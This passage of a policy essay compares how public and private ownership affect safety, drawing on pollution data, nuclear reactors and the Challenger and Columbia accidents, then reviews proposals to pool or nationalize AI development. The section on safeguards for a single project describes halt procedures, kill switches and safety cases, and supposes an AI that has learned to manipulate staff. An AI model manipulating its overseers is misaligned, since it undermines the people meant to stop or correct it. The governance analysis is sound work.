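The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were in violation in a typical year, so a 9% increase means one more facility in violation per hundred. Public ownership added 0.02 health violations a year at a water utility, or one extra every 50 years. The gap in monitoring violations, such as missed tests and late reports, was larger. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of how well managers do their jobs, because a utility can break a health limit just because its river is dirty.

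Violations also don't measure accidents, and some public facilities may have harder jobs, since governments often provide services where private firms will not. Adjusting for local poverty only partly corrects for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, public owners still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results show several differences between public and private systems and broadly agree with their own.

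The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only one of the three results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro count the result for water utilities as support anyway, because their data cover nearly every utility of that size. This seems generous, as chance can produce a gap even in complete data. They also did not test whether public facilities would break fewer rules if regulators fined them more often.

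Still, the first hypothesis predicts fewer violations at public facilities, but the study found more. Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatization "could be a solution" but was not the only one. Governments could also give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### Reactors under new owners

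From the late 1990s, about half of American commercial nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Most of the sellers were private companies too, so the sales show the effect of a stronger profit incentive but provide little evidence about state ownership.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all reactors. If emergency shutdowns fell from ten to seven a year at the sold reactors and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of two a year.

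Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, she lists fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity, which might have been expected to increase incidents.

Her explanation is that improving safety also raised profits. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it is shut down. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

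Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal. The improvement is therefore in doubt, but the replication did not find that the profit-seeking owners were less safe.

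Hausman warns that nobody can directly measure the most important risk, a catastrophe. She thinks reactors always need strict regulation, because the law limits owners' liability and they would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe. A company that expects to close a reactor soon may also skip repairs. The new owners had bought finished reactors and earned money by keeping them running, so they were not racing, whereas a company developing a new technology may earn more by finishing early.

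### Challenger

NASA is a public agency with no shareholders, but it still had deadlines to meet. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint failed.

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, which required many flights. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, an early plan called for a flight every week. In 1985, the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990. NASA flew nine that year, which already strained it, and scheduled 15 for 1986.

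The strain was visible before the Challenger accident. Many contract employees at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch on January 6. NASA had put off buying spare parts to save money, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Managers held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so they could not consider what had gone wrong on that flight.

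The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. The pressure came from the agency's own targets and its promises to customers. NASA launched satellites for private companies and often rearranged flights to suit them, so it behaved somewhat like a business even though it had no shareholders.

### The night before the launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, worried about the forecast of about 26°F at launch time. A cold O-ring is stiff and slow to seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In a telephone conference that evening, according to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

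NASA's booster managers objected. One said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, pointed out that a new temperature limit might delay the launch until April. They also had a technical argument. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and no engineer argued for it. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol changed its recommendation. Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", whereas Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready.

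Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission who had checked Oak Ridge for hazards during the war, pointed out that the engineers could never have produced such proof. The boosters had six of these joints, and five held.

The officials with the final say did not hear about the argument. Mulloy spoke to the shuttle program's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night, but only about the weather in the booster recovery area. Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management, which had settled it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

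No one had invited NASA's safety staff to the conference. The Rogers Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centers reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. In 1983 NASA had stopped requiring the booster managers to report most safety problems to the level above them. A panel on crew safety had lapsed in 1981. NASA had reduced its safety staff because it considered the shuttle "operational", although more flights meant more problems to track.

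Thiokol had a commercial interest, and the Commission concluded that its managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The accident was therefore not purely a public failure, but the customer that pressured Thiokol was a government agency.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle. During Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing as the shuttle reentered the atmosphere on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

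The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA had faced another deadline. The agency was over budget on the International Space Station and had promised to launch the section completing its American core by February 19, 2004. A screen saver sent to managers counted down to the date, much like the clock in Boeing's conference room. Foam had also come off on an October 2002 flight and struck a booster. Managers kept flying without resolving the problem, and the Board thought the schedule had influenced them.

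Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. They asked three times for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests and canceled one that had already reached the military. The Board wrote that engineers again had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures. The Board also judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had recognized the damage early.

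After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters. But the shuttle program still paid for much of the safety work at NASA's centers, so the people checking the program depended on it for money. NASA also handed much of the daily work to a private contractor in 1996 and cut its own staff. The reforms therefore did not give the safety staff enough independence to resist pressure from the program.

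### Normalization of deviance

Both accidents began with a kind of damage that NASA had seen many times. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained Challenger as a result of the "normalization of deviance". An organization notices that something is not working as designed, studies the problem, decides that the risk is acceptable and carries on. The next time, it compares the damage with what it accepted before instead of with the original design, so it can gradually accept much worse damage.

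The O-rings fit this pattern. The design allowed for no damage, but engineers found some on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and concluded that there was a safety margin. In February 1985 a NASA review put the maximum expected erosion of the main O-ring in one type of joint at 0.070 inches. On a flight that spring, the erosion reached 0.171 inches. NASA then imposed a formal restriction on launches, but Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights. The Rogers Commission described a similar progression, in which managers first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

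Vaughan's main claim is that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. They followed the agency's procedures, and by then the pressure to fly had become part of what they considered normal. If she is right, removing the profit motive would not prevent such accidents, because nobody involved thinks they are compromising safety.

One criticism is that this account blames the managers too little. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center that managed the boosters, summarizes the Commission's harsher verdict that managers at the center and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The engineers had not come to accept a launch in freezing weather as normal, and they warned against it the night before. Vaughan answers that the managers judged the warning by their usual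 rules, which required numbers the engineers did not have. That explains why the managers rejected the warning, but not why they didn't tell Aldrich about it.

Normalization of deviance is also a much easier idea to apply after an accident than before one. Every complicated machine behaves unexpectedly, and most surprises turn out to be harmless, so an organization that stopped for all of them would never fly. Managers cannot use the idea to predict which surprise will kill someone. A simple count of O-ring problems would have helped in this case, but nobody at NASA had made one. The Commission noted that only one of the first nine shuttle flights had a problem with the O-rings in the joints that later failed on Challenger, compared with more than half of the next sixteen.

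### Four conditions for safety

The comparisons and the accidents suggest that four conditions matter more than ownership. Researchers have measured parts of the first two, but the evidence for the other two comes from individual cases.

**An independent regulator.** *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) examines what happened when American nuclear regulation became stricter around 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, and critics accused it of silencing its own doubters. Courts and protesters forced it to review new reactors more closely in the years before Congress broke it up. Operating license reviews averaged 21 months for reactors approved before a major court ruling in 1971, and 46 months for those under review when the court ruled.

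Benson found that reactors whose reviews took 1% longer later reported 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents a month, after adjusting for the reactor's technology and age and for economic and political conditions. If that relationship held, reactors whose reviews took 46 months instead of 21 would report about 27% fewer incidents. Benson says his data cannot prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement. He measured the length of reviews, not the regulator's independence, and reviews began to lengthen several years before the regulator became separate. The claim that independence improves safety is therefore an inference, though NASA's record supports it.

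Konisky and Teodoro measured a gap in fines between public and private polluters, but their explanation that smaller penalties lead to more violations is a theory. Hausman likewise infers that reactor owners took care because a shutdown cost them money. Both explanations imply that a state-run program needs some substitute for the losses a careless company would suffer. Fines may not work if taxpayers pay them, so the penalty might have to fall on managers' budgets or careers.

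**Open reporting.** NASA's senior managers could not act on problems that nobody had to report to them. But requiring reports may not be enough. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque studied French reactors, which a largely state-owned company has long operated, in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*. Managers must declare every significant incident, but doing so can hurt them personally, for example by reducing their pay. Some incidents may also go unnoticed. Both problems make any comparison of reported incidents less certain, because a plant whose managers report honestly can look more dangerous than one whose managers hide incidents.

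**Authority to stop work.** On the night before the Challenger launch, a senior NASA engineer said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol could probably have stopped it by repeating its initial advice not to launch, but it gave way to NASA, its customer. The French regulator that held up ITER's welding had no customer to please. The Columbia board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority to approve exceptions to safety requirements, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

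## Proposals to pool or nationalize AI development

People who want to pool AI development have written more about who should own the work than about who could stop it. Some hope that a single project would be free to slow down, while others want one in order to win the race or join it.

### A CERN for AI

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a "CERN for AI", a civilian project in which companies and countries would gradually combine their most advanced work. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes four steps:

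1. Members design secure chips and data centers so that nobody can steal the AI or tamper with it.
2. They do safety research together, test one another's models and agree on how to proceed.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They share it with the world, often in weaker versions.

A company might begin by contributing 1% of its computing power, wait for a competitor to match it and then contribute more, so that no company would have to take a large risk first. Brundage wants the United States to lead. Early members would include its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and countries essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He hopes every country will join eventually, and he thinks the question of China cannot be put off for long.

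One of his aims is to slow down, but he expects the project to speed up first. No company has close to half of the relevant computing power, and the companies' secrets overlap only partly, so pooling both in the third step would probably speed up progress. The project would then be far enough ahead to slow down if its safety research fell behind, though competition from outside developers would limit how long it could wait.

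Haydn Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN is a poor model for developing AI jointly because AI has far more military value than particle physics. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which several American allies helped pay for development in exchange for technology, subcontracts and a better place in the queue for aircraft. He acknowledges that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

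Belfield ranks his partnership against private development and a purely national project. He puts the partnership first for safety, legitimacy and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. The national project comes last for peacefulness, because other states might fear that its owner would use the AI against them. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and he seems generous to the partnership on peacefulness. An alliance that includes every major chip supplier might not be much less threatening to China than the United States alone.

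### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a less famous precedent, Intelsat, the organization that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. They recount its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), written for the research group Forethought.

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The telephone company AT&T was already planning satellites, and letting it build them would probably have been the fastest way to get an international network. But AT&T's network would have served mainly rich countries, and the government wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

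Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a satellite communications system with other countries. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat through interim agreements. COMSAT managed the network and hired competing companies to develop the satellites. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent.

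Votes depended on how much each member used the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On certain matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could only delay those decisions.

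In exchange for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms. From 1973, new agreements capped the U.S. vote at 40% and gave members a way to set up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, but then lost customers to regional satellites and fiber-optic cables. Its members privatized it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that governments can set up a joint commercial project in a few years and hold off competition for a while. It is poor evidence that such a project would slow down, because the United States wanted a quick victory. The US government did pass over the fastest option for foreign policy reasons, so a state can put other goals ahead of speed, but safety was not one of those goals in this case.

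MacAskill drafted a treaty based on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found the project and ban the training of the most advanced AI anywhere else on their territory. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

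MacAskill wants this monopoly largely so that the project can slow down at critical moments, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. But the project would begin with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and considers it a good trade for more control. This is a gamble, because the project would speed up development first, and any later slowdown would depend on leaders nobody has chosen yet.

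His examples of major decisions include setting the AI's aims and deploying it, but not starting or pausing a training run. Unless the members added training runs to the list, the United States could decide alone whether to start or pause one. The other founders would have some protection, since the leaders of each would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers.

China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely, although he and Hadshar describe the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as currently irreplaceable. Countries that agreed to stop training advanced models would receive shares in the project and cheap access to its AI, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

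### A third competitor

Some governments worry more about being left out of the AI race than about its dangers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that middle-ranking countries combine their computing power, data and researchers. According to the paper, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The plan aims to protect these countries' sovereignty, since a country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it or have to accept bad terms.

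Abecassis and colleagues cite Airbus as a precedent. Airbus gave Boeing a strong rival, and this partnership would give one to the American and Chinese developers. In the race model, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between the top two competitors, so a third one far behind makes little difference. The partnership would add to racing pressure only if it worked well enough to come close to the leaders.

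The planners want the proposed project to be a careful competitor. They point out that it would not have to chase quick profits, and they hope that a reputation for responsible work would attract researchers and push other developers to improve. But they also warn that countries must act quickly before the chance to catch up disappears, which is itself a kind of racing pressure.

### Nationalization, public shares and a ban

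Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a program would pool American work to go faster, so it has little in common with proposals meant to relieve racing pressure.

The government might not have to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control who gets scarce materials. If the government took the most advanced chips for its own project, nobody else could train a competitive model. Experts disagree about whether it could do this without further approval from Congress or the courts.

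In 2026 politicians on the left and right showed interest in a milder idea, public stakes in AI companies. In June President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested. In July Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) described a suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to American public funds. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defended public stakes for their "civic dividends".

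Public ownership of shares in AI companies might spread the wealth from AI, but the companies would remain separate and keep competing for customers. The government would also profit when they grew faster, which could make it more reluctant to regulate them.

Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for a complete state takeover, because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Even a complete takeover might not end domestic competition. The US government owned both the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons labs, and it created Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos.

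Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a different remedy in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would leave AI companies in private hands but permanently forbid them to build superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Their definition covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so, and some existing systems may already meet it.

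Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which should improve its chances, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the race model, proposed "open global investment", which would use shares to calm foreign rivals. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop dangerous work, but it would promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would leave out the 96% of people who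 live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts American state ownership at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

### Lead and enmity

In the race model, a longer lead or lower enmity makes the leader safer. The last column below applies that test.

| Proposal | Who would merge | Main rivals left | Is slowing down a goal? | Likely effect |
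|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Willing companies and countries | Non-members, at first including China | Yes, if safety falls behind | Longer lead; lower enmity if China joins |
| Allied partnership | Western companies, with the US and its allies | China | Partly, since it would test AI thoroughly before using it | Longer lead, but China may feel surrounded |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract to nine founding countries | China, unless it joins or stops | Yes | Longer lead; shares and trade penalties pull enmity in opposite directions |
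| Middle-power partnership | Public computing centers and researchers | The US and China | No | Shorter lead if it succeeds |
| US national project | American developers | China | Not in the commission's version | Longer lead, higher enmity |
| Open global investment | All leading companies in one version, none in another | China, and other companies in some versions | Not in itself | Lower enmity; longer lead only with one company |
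| Public shares | Nobody | All of them | No | Little change |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody | Foreign developers | Yes | Lower enmity, but a shrinking lead unless others stop |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American developers merged into a project only as capable as the best of them, it could pause for at most seven months before China caught up. A long pause would need a larger lead or an agreement with China.

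Bostrom's plan would reduce enmity between rivals. Suppose that China is the hostile rival in the earlier example, 0.4 behind an American project that can maintain a safety level of only 0.4. If shares gave China a fifth of the value of an American success, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8, and the safety level the American project could maintain would rise to 0.5. But China would have to believe that the United States would keep paying dividends once it had AGI. Bostrom also expects rival states to keep some projects of their own.

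### How well the old models fit AI

The Manhattan Project and CERN had no established companies to displace, but private firms already have the leading AI models, the staff who built them and most of the chips. CERN's members pooled resources mainly for funding, whereas Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Governments therefore have less to offer AI companies than CERN's members had to offer physicists, although they can still provide security, electricity and protection from competitors.

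AI is also a commercial product, so a merger would not remove the profit motive. MacAskill's project would pay returns to investors, who could include private individuals, and its contractors would want the next contract. DuPont built Hanford for a fee of one dollar, but AI companies are unlikely to accept such terms. Intelsat and Airbus are better precedents here than CERN, and neither tried to slow the development of its technology.

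The biggest difference is how easily a rival could copy AI. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them and has enough chips can run it. The Soviet Union had a description of the plutonium bomb from its spies by 1945, but still needed four years to make the plutonium. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. Theft would reduce the lead to almost nothing, and in the race model the leader's safety level would fall with it. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding countries, if that is technically possible.

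AI's military value makes pooling even harder. CERN excluded military work, and armed forces set up their own satellites outside Intelsat. If a shared AI project excluded military work, its members' military laboratories might keep racing outside it. If it included military work, it would look more threatening to everyone else. Brundage is unsure what to do about this and calls it one of the hardest parts of his plan.

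Intelsat faced much weaker foreign competition than an AI coalition would. The Soviet Union used long-distance communications mostly within its own borders, so it had little reason to build a worldwide system, and the one it launched in 1971 stayed small. China has much stronger reasons to compete in AI. But the supply of chips favors a coalition, because TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML have no real substitutes. That gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites, and it might let them hold China back for some years, though China is already building its own supply chain.

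### Breathing room or a fiercer race?

Supporters of a single project say its leaders could decide to stop it, as Eisenhower did with nuclear testing. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize AI, agrees that this would be an advantage. Competition weakens companies' promises to pause, as it did at Anthropic, but a single American project could apply one set of rules to everyone in the country.

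Critics reply that a national project would shift the race from companies to states. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers. The race would also increase the danger of losing control of the AI, and a government that won could undermine democracy.

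Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values both holding back at 3, racing alone at 2, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half, so each country mainly needs good evidence of whether the other will hold back.

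If racing alone were worth 4, however, racing would be worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether leaders think winning alone would be better than a safe draw. Trump apparently does, judging by his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. They also argue that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

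Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing. In 1942 the United States did not know that Germany had decided against a full bomb program, but now it has time to find out what China is doing before starting a crash program for AI.

Other critics object to putting so much power in one place. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong, since few people would want private companies to sell atomic bombs.

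Secrecy makes the concern about power more serious. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn about it until he became president after Roosevelt's death. A government that controlled the most capable AI might also be able to automate police work, intelligence and propaganda, leaving it less dependent on people who could refuse to cooperate.

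Brundage would keep the AI in one place but spread out the power to decide how it is used. For example, the most important decisions could require approval from many countries or from randomly chosen citizens. He also distinguishes keeping the weights secret from keeping the whole project secret, which he thinks would keep out useful criticism and frighten other countries. He therefore wants the project to explain its methods and protect whistleblowers. He would still try dividing technical secrets among teams to limit leaks. This is compartmentalization again, and he admits that too much of it could make the project impossible to trust.

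MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, since each member would insist on checks against the others. This is plausible, but the checks take time. He lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of his plan, and ITER's members took years to fix their project's bureaucracy. If a shared AI project became as slow as ITER, it would lose its lead without becoming any safer.

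### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of how a centralized American project could stop itself. Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no dealings with the AI, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would have to follow, perhaps within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

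The project would also need the board's permission to begin training a model, to continue after the first stage of training, to use the model internally and to give it access to more systems. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board voted to let them.

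These rules reverse the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet produce a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause.

She adds a channel for dissent, modeled partly on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a panel reviews an employee's objection and a representative can speak for the employee to preserve anonymity. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. NASA had safety staff too, but they depended on the managers they were checking. Congress would therefore have to give the board its own legal authority, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, and probably its own budget.

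Even a powerful board would have to consider what China was doing. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake it. She wants the project to develop ways to check whether other countries are obeying limits on AI, so that stopping remains a realistic choice.

### International limits

Agreements among several countries to limit AI development would relieve the pressure between states without requiring anyone to merge their AI programs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill would make such agreements a goal of American foreign policy.

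Training the largest models takes enormous data centers full of specialized chips, which may make compliance easier to check. Belfield describes chips that would report their location, or that would start a large training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it. Engineers would have to build these features into new chips, and a country could still hide older chips that lack them.

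Finke considers how an agreement might end. He imagines one in which China and the NATO countries cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Researchers would still find more efficient methods under the cap, so AI would keep improving, but more slowly. He surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that sets out conditions for ending the treaty entirely.

A fixed expiry date would be simple, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race, as the Soviet Union seems to have prepared its 1961 tests during the moratorium. Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organization would work out when it was safe to raise the cap. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months to build. The remaining members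 would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.
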